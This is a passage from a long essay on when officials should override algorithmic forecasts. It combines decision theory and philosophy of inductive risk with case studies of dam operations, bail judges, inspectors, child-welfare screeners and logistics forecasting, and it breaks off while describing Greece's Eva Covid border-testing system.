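A forecast's greater accuracy therefore shows that an override is wrong only when the official is disputing a fact. A simple precaution is to require officials to write down both their probability and their valuation before the outcome is known. They will then find it harder to pass one off as the other afterwards.

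### Inductive risk

So far the forecaster has supplied the probability and the minister the values. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the work can be divided this way. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argued that it cannot. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

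Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inject children needs more confidence than a vet deciding whether to inject pet monkeys, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both. The scientist should give both the same probability and let each apply the values that fit the decision, which is how the cost-loss rule divides the work between forecaster and decision-maker.

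Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that scientists who report a probability of 25 percent are accepting the hypothesis that it is 25 percent, and so must make another judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and conceded that the difficulties might be fatal to it.

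Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the more practical objection that values influence research long before anyone reports a probability. Her main example is a 1978 study by Dow Chemical toxicologists that regulators relied on when they set limits for dioxins. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions, for the company, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the paper industry, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. On the last occasion, seven experts could not agree and settled the classification by majority vote. Treating borderline growths as harmless risks leaving the public exposed, while treating them as cancers risks burdening industry with needless rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved the problem, because the livers of the most heavily dosed animals showed other signs of poisoning.

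Forecasters make similar choices. They decide whether "flood" means water over the riverbank or water in people's houses. They also decide how training penalises errors, which is partly why ECMWF's model made hurricanes too weak. *Reply to MacGillivray* points out that even hedging involves a choice, because a more cautious claim is less informative. A forecaster who says "between 10 and 40 percent" will be wrong less often than one who says 25 percent, but a minister whose threshold is 33 percent can't tell from that range whether to act.

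Douglas is right that these judgments are unavoidable, but it matters how easily someone else can detect their effects. If a developer's choices make flood probabilities too low, a routine calibration check will reveal the error. Jeffrey's division of labour therefore works fairly well for weather forecasts, but it works badly for dioxin slides and for projections of flood damage in 2060, which nobody can check in time. Calibration checks also miss the effects of some choices. Two models can both be calibrated even if one is better at separating dangerous days from safe ones in cities and the other is better at it in villages. The developer's priorities may well determine which of the two gets built.

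### Whose loss counts

The two valuations in the worked example could come from house prices. A thousand homes worth 100,000 each make a loss of 100 million, and a thousand worth 30,000 each make a loss of 30 million. A ministry that measured losses by market value would protect the richer town at a forecast of 10 percent but the poorer one only at 33 percent, with the same number of families at risk in each. The difference would come from how the ministry valued losses, not from misreading a forecast. The ministry could count households instead, but that would also be a value judgment.

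The cost and the loss also often fall on different people. In Douglas's example, industry bears the cost of excessive regulation and the public bears the consequences of too little. If the minister protects the town by diverting the river onto farmland, the farmers bear the cost of 10 million. The rule shows that the town gains more than the farmers lose, but not that the farmers should bear the cost without compensation.

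When losses fall on future people, the decision can depend on the treasury's discount rate, which those people have no say in choosing. Suppose a sea wall costs 10 million today and would prevent a possible loss of 100 million in fifty years. Economists usually discount later losses by a fixed rate for each year of delay. At 3 percent a year, the loss counts as about 23 million today, so the wall is worth building only if the probability of the loss is above a threshold of 44 percent. At 1 percent, the loss counts as 61 million and the threshold is 16 percent. A forecast of 25 percent therefore supports building the wall at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

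An average over many decisions is a poor guide when some losses are irreversible. Money saved in three dry years can pay to rebuild a bridge in the fourth, but it can't bring back the dead. The minimax rule instead picks the action with the least bad worst case. In the worked example, the worst case is 10 million with barriers and 100 million without, so a minister who followed minimax would protect the town at any flood probability above zero and wouldn't need the forecast. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic as a general rule but accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, and said that nobody had explained when. A less drastic approach gives irreversible losses a much higher value. If the flood loss is valued at 1 billion, the threshold for protecting the town falls to 1 percent.

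The decision also depends on whether the minister can wait. Suppose tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be 0 or 50 percent. If the barriers would work just as well tomorrow, waiting halves their expected cost to 5 million, so a minister who accepts both the 25 percent forecast and the 100 million damage estimate should still not put them up today. But if barriers put up tomorrow would prevent only half the damage, the expected cost of waiting is 17.5 million, compared with 10 million for acting now, so she should act now.

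### Wivenhoe Dam

Dam operators face most of these problems at once. Water they keep for the next drought takes up space they may need for the next flood, and they have to decide how much to release before the rain arrives. Decisions at the two reservoirs below did not depend on an AI model, but both cases show what has to happen between a forecast and a good decision.

Wivenhoe Dam, on the Brisbane River in Queensland, stores drinking water and reduces floods. Roughly half of the river's catchment lies below the dam, so the operators can't hold back the rain that falls there. In January 2011 heavy rain filled the reservoir. To keep water from spilling over the top of the dam, the engineers released a large volume while the tributaries downstream were already high, and much of Brisbane and Ipswich flooded. A store owner later brought a class action for about 6,500 flood victims. *NSW Supreme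 Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* (2021), a history of the case, reports that about 800 million Australian dollars in compensation was at stake.

The victims argued that the engineers should have made substantial releases days earlier, based on the rainfall forecasts. Early releases would have submerged bridges and disrupted rural communities, and if the rain had not come, the region could have lost drinking water. The dam's operating manual had already ranked the main harms, putting dam failure first, urban flooding second and bridge closures third. An engineer who prioritized keeping bridges open over protecting the city would therefore have been substituting his own values for those in the manual.

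The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2019), where the victims had sued, found that the engineers had done something of this kind. It held that they had failed to follow the manual, including its ranking of urban flooding above rural bridges, and that these failures were systemic, not mistakes made in the heat of the moment. The court held SunWater, the State of Queensland and Seqwater, which owns the dam, liable. SunWater and the State settled, but Seqwater appealed and won in the New South Wales Court of Appeal's *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021). Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal* reports that the victims then failed in the High Court.

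Both courts held that the engineers had to consider forecast rain as well as rain that had already fallen, but they disagreed about how to predict the reservoir's level, which determined the strategy under the manual. The trial judge held that the engineers had to assume they would release no water, while the appeal judges held that they could allow for releases. Assuming no releases gives a higher predicted level for the same rain, which calls for switching sooner to the strategy that protects the city. Allowing for releases may leave the engineers with the strategy that protects bridges. The trial judge's findings of negligence for 6 to 9 January depended on the no-release assumption, so they failed when the appeal judges rejected it.

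The appeal judges also applied a more lenient standard. Under Queensland law, a public authority is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority in its position could have considered it reasonable. The ruling therefore does not show that the engineers made the best use of the forecasts, since an official's failure to act on a forecast can be lawful even when it is expensive.

### Lake Mendocino

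The US Army Corps of Engineers controls flood releases from Lake Mendocino in northern California. Under a manual from the 1950s, its operators had to release water to make room for the next storm, whether or not one was coming. They did so after two large storms early in one season, and the region then had one of its driest years on record, according to Maven's Notebook's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*. Even a perfect forecast would not have prevented the releases, because the manual gave operators no way to use it.

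The alternative is forecast-informed reservoir operation, in which operators keep or release water partly according to expected inflows. *Real-time Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a 2017 Mock Operations Test* describes a version in which operators use an ensemble of 15-day streamflow forecasts to choose releases that manage the risk of the lake reaching a critical level. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and that choice serves the same purpose as the minister's $C/L$. *Lake Mendocino Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Final Viability Assessment* (Jasperse, Ralph and colleagues, 2020) compared four forecast-based plans with the existing rules. The goal was to store more water without reducing flood protection, so the plans' designers did not have to put a price on a flood.

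Trials began under temporary exemptions from the manual. In the 2020 water year, the third driest in 127 years, forecast-informed operation raised storage by 19 percent, or more than 11,000 acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres), according to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025). Sonoma Water, the local water agency, says in *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations* that this water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021. The Corps adopted a revised manual in October 2025, and Sonoma Water estimates the first-year gain at 20 percent, about as much water as 45,000 households use.

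These gains are estimates, since nobody can observe how much the lake would have held under the old rules, and they come from organisations that developed the programme. But a reservoir that keeps water it would otherwise have released does hold more. The evidence on safety is weaker. Sonoma Water reports no increase in downstream flooding over seven years of trials, but seven years is too short to learn much about a once-in-a-century flood. The case for safety depends more on simulations of past storms.

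The revised manual also allows some overrides. When the forecasts and decision tools indicate that it is safe, the Corps may store up to 11,650 acre-feet of water in space previously reserved for floods, but it does not have to. An operator who distrusts a dry forecast can release the water anyway. If she is wrong, the region loses some of its summer supply. The manual does not give her the same discretion to keep the extra water when the forecasts indicate danger, where a mistake could flood the towns downstream.

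## What officials know that the algorithm does not

Premise 3 is that officials who override the algorithm seldom know better. A single release of water at Lake Mendocino can't test this, because a test requires many overrides. The best evidence comes from courts, inspections and child welfare, where officials make the same sort of decision every day.

### The broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' informal judgement with a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well in every one. But Meehl also gave the standard example of when to ignore a formula. Suppose it predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight. If a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account, she should predict that he will stay at home.

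The example works because the fact is certain and nearly settles the outcome. Most facts are weaker. If the formula is right 90 percent of the time in cases like this one, the odds are 9 to 1 that the man will go. To reverse the prediction, a new fact has to be more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go. A broken leg easily meets that standard. Looking tired at breakfast might be twice as common among people who stay at home, which lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82 percent. The clinician should still predict that he will go.

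Meehl argued that mental health professionals rarely have information as clear as a broken leg, according to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*. Officials probably believe they have it more often than they do, because almost every case file contains an unusual fact that feels like a reason to depart from the formula. They also seldom find out how often the formula was right despite such a fact. If a judge jails a defendant because he seemed agitated, the judge cannot find out whether the defendant would have returned to court.

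### How often an override has to be right

For a yes-or-no decision, overriding the algorithm turns a right answer into a wrong one or a wrong answer into a right one. Suppose an official overrides $n$ cases and the algorithm was wrong in $w$ of them. She corrects $w$ answers and spoils $n-w$, so the number of right answers changes by

$$w-(n-w)=2w-n.$$

This is positive only if $w$ is more than half of $n$. So if both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides help only when the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

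Suppose the algorithm is right in 85 of 100 cases and the official overrides 20.

| Real errors among the 20 overrides | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 3 (choosing at random) | 71 |
| 8 | 81 |
| 10 | 85 |
| 15 (every error the algorithm made) | 95 |

An official who finds 8 of the algorithm's 15 errors does far better than chance but still makes the decisions worse. She has to find at least 11 to improve them.

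The test gets harder to pass as algorithms improve. If the algorithm is right in 95 of 100 cases, it makes only 5 errors, so 20 overrides must lower accuracy even if the official catches all 5. A department can therefore sometimes tell that its staff override too often without reviewing individual cases, by checking whether the override rate is more than twice the algorithm's error rate.

When the two errors have different costs, the threshold moves. If a correct override saves $B$ and a mistaken one costs $K$, overriding pays when the probability that the algorithm is wrong exceeds

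$$\frac{K}{B+K}.$$

The minister's flood barriers cost 10 million and would prevent a loss of 100 million. If the algorithm recommends leaving the town unprotected, a correct override saves 90 million and a mistaken one wastes 10 million, so she needs only a 10 percent chance that the recommendation is wrong. If it recommends barriers, she needs to be more than 90 percent sure that no flood is coming to refuse them. An official can therefore justify a cautious override with fairly weak private information, but she needs evidence nearly as decisive as a broken leg before she exposes people to a danger that the algorithm has flagged.

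### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city to test whether judges make better decisions than a risk tool when they override it. A bail judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age and past arrests, then recommends release or detention. Judges jailed 12 percent of the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and released 54 percent of those whom it recommended jailing.

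Bail suits this test because the law gives judges a single aim, which is to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. A judge can't lawfully defend an override by citing another goal. She may still prefer to release more or fewer people than the tool's designers did, and a stricter judge may see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who is stricter than the designers but ranks defendants as the tool does would have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm in this comparison.

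The harder problem is that the algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges jailed, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done. But defendants arrested at the same time and place got whichever judge was on duty, which is close to random assignment, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their cases show how often such defendants miss court or are arrested again. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if every defendant below that score had been released. They repeated this for a range of scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at each judge's release rate.

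Across 37,855 cases and 62 judges, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges did worse than if the same share of defendants had been released at random.

The lottery result is the most startling and the least certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share of judges who do worse than chance could be about half. According to the paper, releasing everyone would also have reduced the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9 to 14.7 percent. But 17 percent of defendants stayed in jail, and releasing them too would have raised total misconduct from about 13 to about 15 cases per 100 defendants.

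Luck doesn't appear to explain the good judges' results, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. Individual scores were noisy, so Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. The better group overrode the algorithm about as often as the worse group, at the same risk scores and for similar defendants. Experience, party and a law degree made no detectable difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

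The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the algorithm's inputs, and the two models performed almost identically. The better judges outperformed their model, so they apparently found something useful in the rest of the file. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, and would have made better decisions if they had applied their usual habits to the algorithm's inputs and ignored everything else.

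Some of the weaker judges' mistakes seem to come from treating uninformative facts as important. They were much less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing than the better judges to release defendants for whom court staff had noted an aggravating factor, even though this did predict misconduct. They overreacted to unrelated cases as well. After a hearing for a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. For judges as a whole, the fall was concentrated among defendants whom the tool rated low-risk, and misconduct did not detectably decline.

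In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. The sample is small, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately. But their answers fit the court records, in which the better judges more often ordered drug treatment or supervision and the weaker ones more often set cash bail.

This study may not generalise to other officials, because bail judges had very little chance to learn anything about the defendant. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The study therefore shows only how most of them used a few extra lines of written information. An official who has walked along the levee or visited the family might do better.

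### Restaurant inspectors

Restaurant inspectors do see the places they judge. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, evaluated a trial in a city inspections department that wanted to find more health violations. The department drew up three rankings of restaurants:

- the inspectors' own;
- one based on each restaurant's average number of past violations;
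- one from a machine-learning model that used past violations and data from the review site Yelp.

It mixed the top restaurants from all three into lists in random order and gave them to inspectors over four periods of two weeks.

Restaurants the algorithms picked had over 50 percent more violations than the inspectors' own picks. A simple average did almost as well as the machine-learning model. But inspectors were only half as likely to visit the algorithms' picks as the restaurants they had ranked highly themselves.

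Suppose the inspectors' picks average 2 violations each and the algorithms' picks average 3. An inspector who visits 40 of her own picks and 20 of the algorithms' finds 140 violations. She would find 160 if she reversed the proportions, and 180 if she spent all 60 visits on the algorithms' picks.

Inspectors might have had other good reasons for their choices, such as reducing travel time or catching up on overdue visits. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that the inspectors' choices did either, or that they gave priority to serious violations or popular restaurants. This matters for premise 3 because officials who are less accurate than an algorithm can often say that they were pursuing another goal, and here the researchers could measure several of the most likely alternative goals.

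Inspectors probably didn't reject recommendations out of dislike for computers, because the department didn't make clear to them that algorithms were behind some of the recommendations. Friendship with owners is also unlikely to explain the rejections, because the department moved inspectors to a different neighbourhood every two years. The researchers found some evidence that inspectors rejected restaurants that didn't fit their own rules of thumb about which places are dirty.

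The working paper is preliminary and covers one department. Nobody knows what inspectors would have found in the restaurants they skipped, though the researchers doubt that this explains the whole gap. They also interviewed 29 departments covering 37 cities. All left inspectors considerable freedom to set priorities, and those that had tried sophisticated algorithms had gone back to something simpler. They may have lost little by switching back, given how well the simple average performed.

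### Pollution inspectors in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for some plants and assigned the extra visits at random, so officials could not choose where to send them. J-PAL's project summary of the same name gives a sample of 960 industrial plants.

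The extra work raised compliance only slightly. Plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited, according to the abstract of the study's 2014 version, but the regulator was no more likely to find the extreme polluters, which Duflo and colleagues define as plants emitting several times the legal limit.

When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it focused on those that officials expected to be the dirtiest. These might receive ten visits a year, while half of the plants received less than one. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits officials chose reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random visits would have.

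So these officials knew something useful, and a rule that didn't use their knowledge would have wasted most of its inspections. This contradicts any claim that discretion is generally no better than a lottery, but it doesn't directly contradict premise 3, because the experiment compared officials with random choice and not with a forecast. The restaurant inspectors would probably have beaten a lottery too, yet they did worse than an average of past violations. A Gujarati plant's past readings might likewise contain much of what the officials knew. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information on pollution, which an algorithm might improve on. To test this, the regulator would need to have an algorithm choose the visits for another group of plants.

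The comparison with random visits shows the risk of removing discretion before a good replacement exists. A ministry worried that officials will spare their friends when choosing which plants to inspect might assign inspections by lot. In Gujarat that would have prevented such favouritism, but it would also have left more of the worst polluters uninspected.

### Child-welfare screeners

The strongest evidence in favour of overrides comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the risk that the child would be the subject of another report or end up in care outside the home. If the predicted risk of going into care was high enough, the tool flagged the case, and workers needed a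 supervisor's approval to drop it.

For some time, the database wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. The error created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose, and researchers later recalculated what the scores should have been.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers often compensated for the fault. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher than the one shown, compared with about 30 percent of the rest. The results of the investigations supported these decisions. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led the county to open a case and offer services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases in that range.

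The workers took account of the tool's score and still noticed many cases in which it was too low. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that it would have flagged, and afterwards 71 percent. This increase matters because workers who ignored the tool could have produced the same pattern, since their decisions would have followed the real risk whatever the screen showed.

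The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. In the 2020 analysis, workers investigated 66 percent of all flagged cases and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake, so they caught some of the errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a follow-up with firmer statistical controls, confirmed that workers caught scores that were too low. It also found hints that mistaken flags led workers to investigate too much, but only 41 cases had such a flag. The follow-up also found that the fault did not affect cases at random. Cases with understated scores were riskier than their corrected scores implied, and workers may have been responding to that extra risk.

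De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the hotline workers' success largely to their continued access to information. The workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. Their private information differed from Meehl's broken leg, which no one had meant the formula to include, because the tool should have used the facts they could see but had lost them.

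The study therefore shows that officials can beat a broken algorithm, but not whether their overrides improve on a working one. Overrides may be worth keeping as a safeguard against faults, even if they do some harm in normal times. Suppose that they add 2 wrong decisions in every 100 while the system works and prevent 20 in every 100 while it has a fault. They then reduce errors overall if the system is faulty more than about 9 percent of the time. A department that finds and repairs faults quickly has less need of this safeguard, though its staff's overrides may be how it notices faults.

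Human discretion also narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Fogliato and colleagues found that workers investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of other reports. If the tool alone had chosen the same number of cases, the rates would have been 66 and 51 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends partly on how much of the difference in scores reflects real danger to children, which these figures don't measure.

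*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of the hotline, found that senior screeners persistently sent more cases for investigation than junior and temporary staff did, even when the reports had the same characteristics and the same score from the tool. Whether a family was investigated therefore depended partly on which screener handled the report.

### From old risk scores to newer AI systems

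The tools in these studies are simple by current standards. The bail tool is a points system, and one of the two restaurant algorithms is an average. Most risk tools used in criminal justice also rely on old statistical methods. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, found only one tool in real use that relied on advanced machine learning, which was used by Pennsylvania's parole board.

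The older tools aren't especially accurate either. A common measure is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a person who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and the review cites results of 64 to 73 percent for pretrial tools. Most bail judges did worse than an algorithm of roughly this kind, so the result can't be explained by the algorithm being unusually accurate.

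Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs as the city's tool. On average, the model lowered misconduct by 0.4 percentage points more than the tool did, and the estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose from 90 to 95 percent. The gain is small, probably because a short list of facts about age and past arrests contains limited information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence for machine learning in crime prediction mixed, and suggest that it helps most with richer data, such as text, audio and video.

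Newer AI systems can use that kind of data, and this ability may matter more for premise 3 than their accuracy on the old inputs. A system that processes a caseworker's notes or the audio of a hotline call has some of the information that only the official used to have. If engineers log the opening of a relief channel and the flood model uses that log, the governor loses one of her best reasons to override the forecast.

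But it also becomes harder for officials to tell which of their information the system lacks. A bail judge can read the list of factors in a points system and see that it omits mental illness. A governor whose flood model uses thousands of variables may not be able to tell whether it already accounts for the relief channel. If it does and she lowers the forecast because of the channel, she counts its effect twice. Developers could help by listing recent local changes that are not yet in the model's data, which would be more useful to her than a general explanation of how the model works.

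Making a model more sophisticated does little to correct faulty data. If it receives zeros in place of real readings, it can fail as badly as a simple model, and officials can catch the error only if they can still see the original readings and know how to interpret them. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether call workers who started after the tool arrived would have done as well as those who had worked without it. The longer an agency relies on a good system, the fewer of its staff will have that experience.

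The bail result applies least to specialists who get quick, regular feedback. Hurricane forecasters learn within days how a storm moved, and they already use AI guidance in their own forecasts. A bail judge may wait months to learn what a released defendant did, and never learns what a jailed one would have done. Governors are closer to the judges in this respect, and they make far fewer decisions. The judges in the study averaged about 600 cases each, which was generally still too few to tell reliably which individuals were better than the algorithm. A governor may be among the best 10 percent, but if she considers only five evacuations in her career, neither she nor the voters will ever have enough evidence to show it.

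## Overriding algorithms in logistics

Logistics is a good place to test premise 3. Managers who order stock may override an algorithm hundreds of times a month, and within weeks they can count what ran out and what was left over. A governor, by contrast, decides on too few evacuations for anyone to tell whether her judgment is more accurate than the model's forecasts. Most of the evidence from logistics, however, comes from companies.

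### From a forecast to a delivery

Suppose a regional store supplies malaria treatments to a clinic. Its software forecasts that the clinic will need 500 next month, with a typical error of 100. If the clinic had exactly 500, it would run out about half the time, so the software adds a margin. If officials accept a 5 percent risk of running out and the errors follow a bell curve, the target is

$$500 + 1.64 \times 100 = 664.$$

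With 300 treatments in stock and 100 on the way, the software orders 264 more. If several clinics together request more than the store has, it calculates each clinic's share, then plans the loads and routes.

Choosing a 5 percent risk of running out is a value judgement, because it treats a missing treatment as 19 times as bad as an unused one. If an unused treatment causes a loss of $C_o$ and a missing one a loss of $C_u$, the average loss is lowest when the risk of running out equals $C_o/(C_o+C_u)$. This has the same form as the break-even condition for overrides.

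A person can intervene at any stage, from the forecast to the driver's route, and the choice of stage matters. Suppose a manager thinks a 5 percent chance of running out is too high for malaria drugs, but raises the forecast to 700 instead of lowering the accepted risk. The software adds its usual margin and sets a stock target of 864, and anyone who later reads the forecast will think she expected 700 patients.

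### Adjusted forecasts at four companies

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts at a retailer, a food company, a drug company's subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products, all based in Britain. Software produced the forecasts, and the companies' forecasters then changed 75 percent of them. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) published a peer-reviewed analysis of the data.

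At the three manufacturers, the forecasters' changes to the software's forecasts reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. So the forecasters knew something useful, which counts against premise 3. But they adjusted the software's forecasts rather than discarding them, and some kinds of adjustment worked much better than others.

Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that forecasters make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong. Downward adjustments also did much better than upward ones. More than a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, as when the software forecasts 600 units, a forecaster raises it to 650 and the company sells 580. The likely cause is optimism, which colleagues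 in sales and marketing encourage. According to Fildes and Goodwin, if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, accuracy would have improved by over 20 percentage points instead of 3.6.

That figure should be read with care because average percentage error favours low forecasts. If demand is 100, the lowest possible forecast is zero, an error of 100 percent, while a forecast of 400 has an error of 300 percent. Upward adjustments also did worse on the median error, which a few huge overestimates can't distort, so the people making them probably were too optimistic. But for a health ministry, running out is usually worse than having too much, and it shouldn't ban upward adjustments because of a measure that penalises overestimates more heavily.

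The retailer's forecasters raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent when they adjusted forecasts upward. They were often estimating a level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than the most likely sales, so that the company would know how much to stock. Comparing their forecasts with actual sales is therefore unfair to them, but they had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable or checked whether they were overstocking.

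An auditor reviewing a ministry's overrides could make the same mistake. If a log shows only that a manager raised a forecast from 500 to 700, the auditor can't tell whether she expected more patients or wanted a larger safety margin. Written reasons would help, but they may be hard to get. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69 percent of companies claimed to record their reasons for adjusting forecasts, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

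### Merchants and warehouse workers

Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* reports a more direct test of overrides at a car parts retailer. The company's software flagged parts for removal from particular stores, but its merchants could keep them there. For the experiment, the company followed the software in about 15 percent of stores, chosen at random, and the merchants in the rest. It could therefore observe outcomes with and without the override, which the researchers who studied bail judges could only estimate.

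The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall but increased it for parts whose sales were still growing. The software probably had too little sales history for these parts, while a merchant might know that a new car model was selling well locally. The losses came from mature and declining parts, for which the software had years of data. The experiment tested only decisions to keep parts that the software would have removed, so it doesn't show whether merchants are any better at deciding what to drop.

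Managers also override the timing of orders. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes a field experiment in which store managers delayed orders the system recommended and ordered early when it recommended none.

Companies may be able to tell in advance which overrides will help. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where managers can override the prices that algorithms set. Some overrides helped and others did harm, but the researchers could predict which well enough for the company to block the harmful ones. The experiments tested pricing rather than logistics, but they suggest that a government department could allow some overrides and block others.

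People sometimes override an algorithm for reasons that have little to do with who knows better. At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells warehouse workers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages. In roughly three-quarters of these cases they switched to a larger box, and packing took about 50 percent longer, according to a summary by the researcher Christina Imdahl. Sometimes the workers had found a better solution than the algorithm's, and sometimes they could not or would not exactly follow instructions that would have worked.

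Sun and colleagues responded by changing the algorithm to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjust its instructions for those packages in advance. In a large field experiment at Alibaba, they randomly assigned orders to the old or new version. Workers switched the targeted packages to larger boxes less often, with the rate falling from 29.5 to 23.8 percent, and average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5 percent. The change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year, according to *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), an article from one researcher's university.

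The new instructions call for less tightly packed boxes but work better in practice. Governments can use the same approach. If a ministry's drivers keep leaving the planned route at the same river crossing, the ministry should probably check the plan before disciplining them.

### From companies to governments

The merchants' success in overriding the algorithm for growing products probably extends to governments, because it depends on how much data the algorithm has. A ministry that supplies a new refugee camp or introduces a new vaccine has little past data to forecast from, much like a merchant with a new part. Officials' knowledge is likely to be most useful in these cases, and least useful for a clinic that has ordered the same drugs for ten years.

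Large adjustments may not have the same advantage in government. If Fildes and Goodwin are right, that advantage depends on forecasters expecting blame for big mistakes, but a minister may expect more blame for following a model that fails than for overriding one that was right. The direction of bias could also change. A programme director whose budget depends on demand has a reason to push forecasts up, as a sales team does, while a finance ministry has a reason to push them down.

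The merchant experiment's measure of success doesn't apply to government either. A company loses money by keeping a slow-selling part in a remote store, but a health ministry may be right to stock snake antivenom in a remote clinic even if it throws the antivenom away unused in most years. A ministry could copy the experiment for paper and soap by disallowing overrides of the algorithm in a random share of stores, but few people would accept random assignment for antivenom.

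Companies have not settled how much discretion to allow. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs* reports that managers complained about software that recommended staffing cuts after a brief slowdown in packages, while an Amazon planning document called for stricter enforcement. Without measured results, outsiders cannot tell who was right. But some algorithmic errors are so obvious that a person with no forecasting skill could catch them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe pricing software that listed thousands of products at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000.

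### Eva at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists with enough Covid tests for only about one in six arriving households. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, the system that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from August until the end of October. Eva used reinforcement learning, which means it learned from the results of its earlier choices.

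Travellers filled in a form at least 24 hours before they arrived. Eva grouped them by country, and in a few cases by region, and estimated what share of each group was infected. It then chose whom to test and used the results to update its estimates a day or two later.

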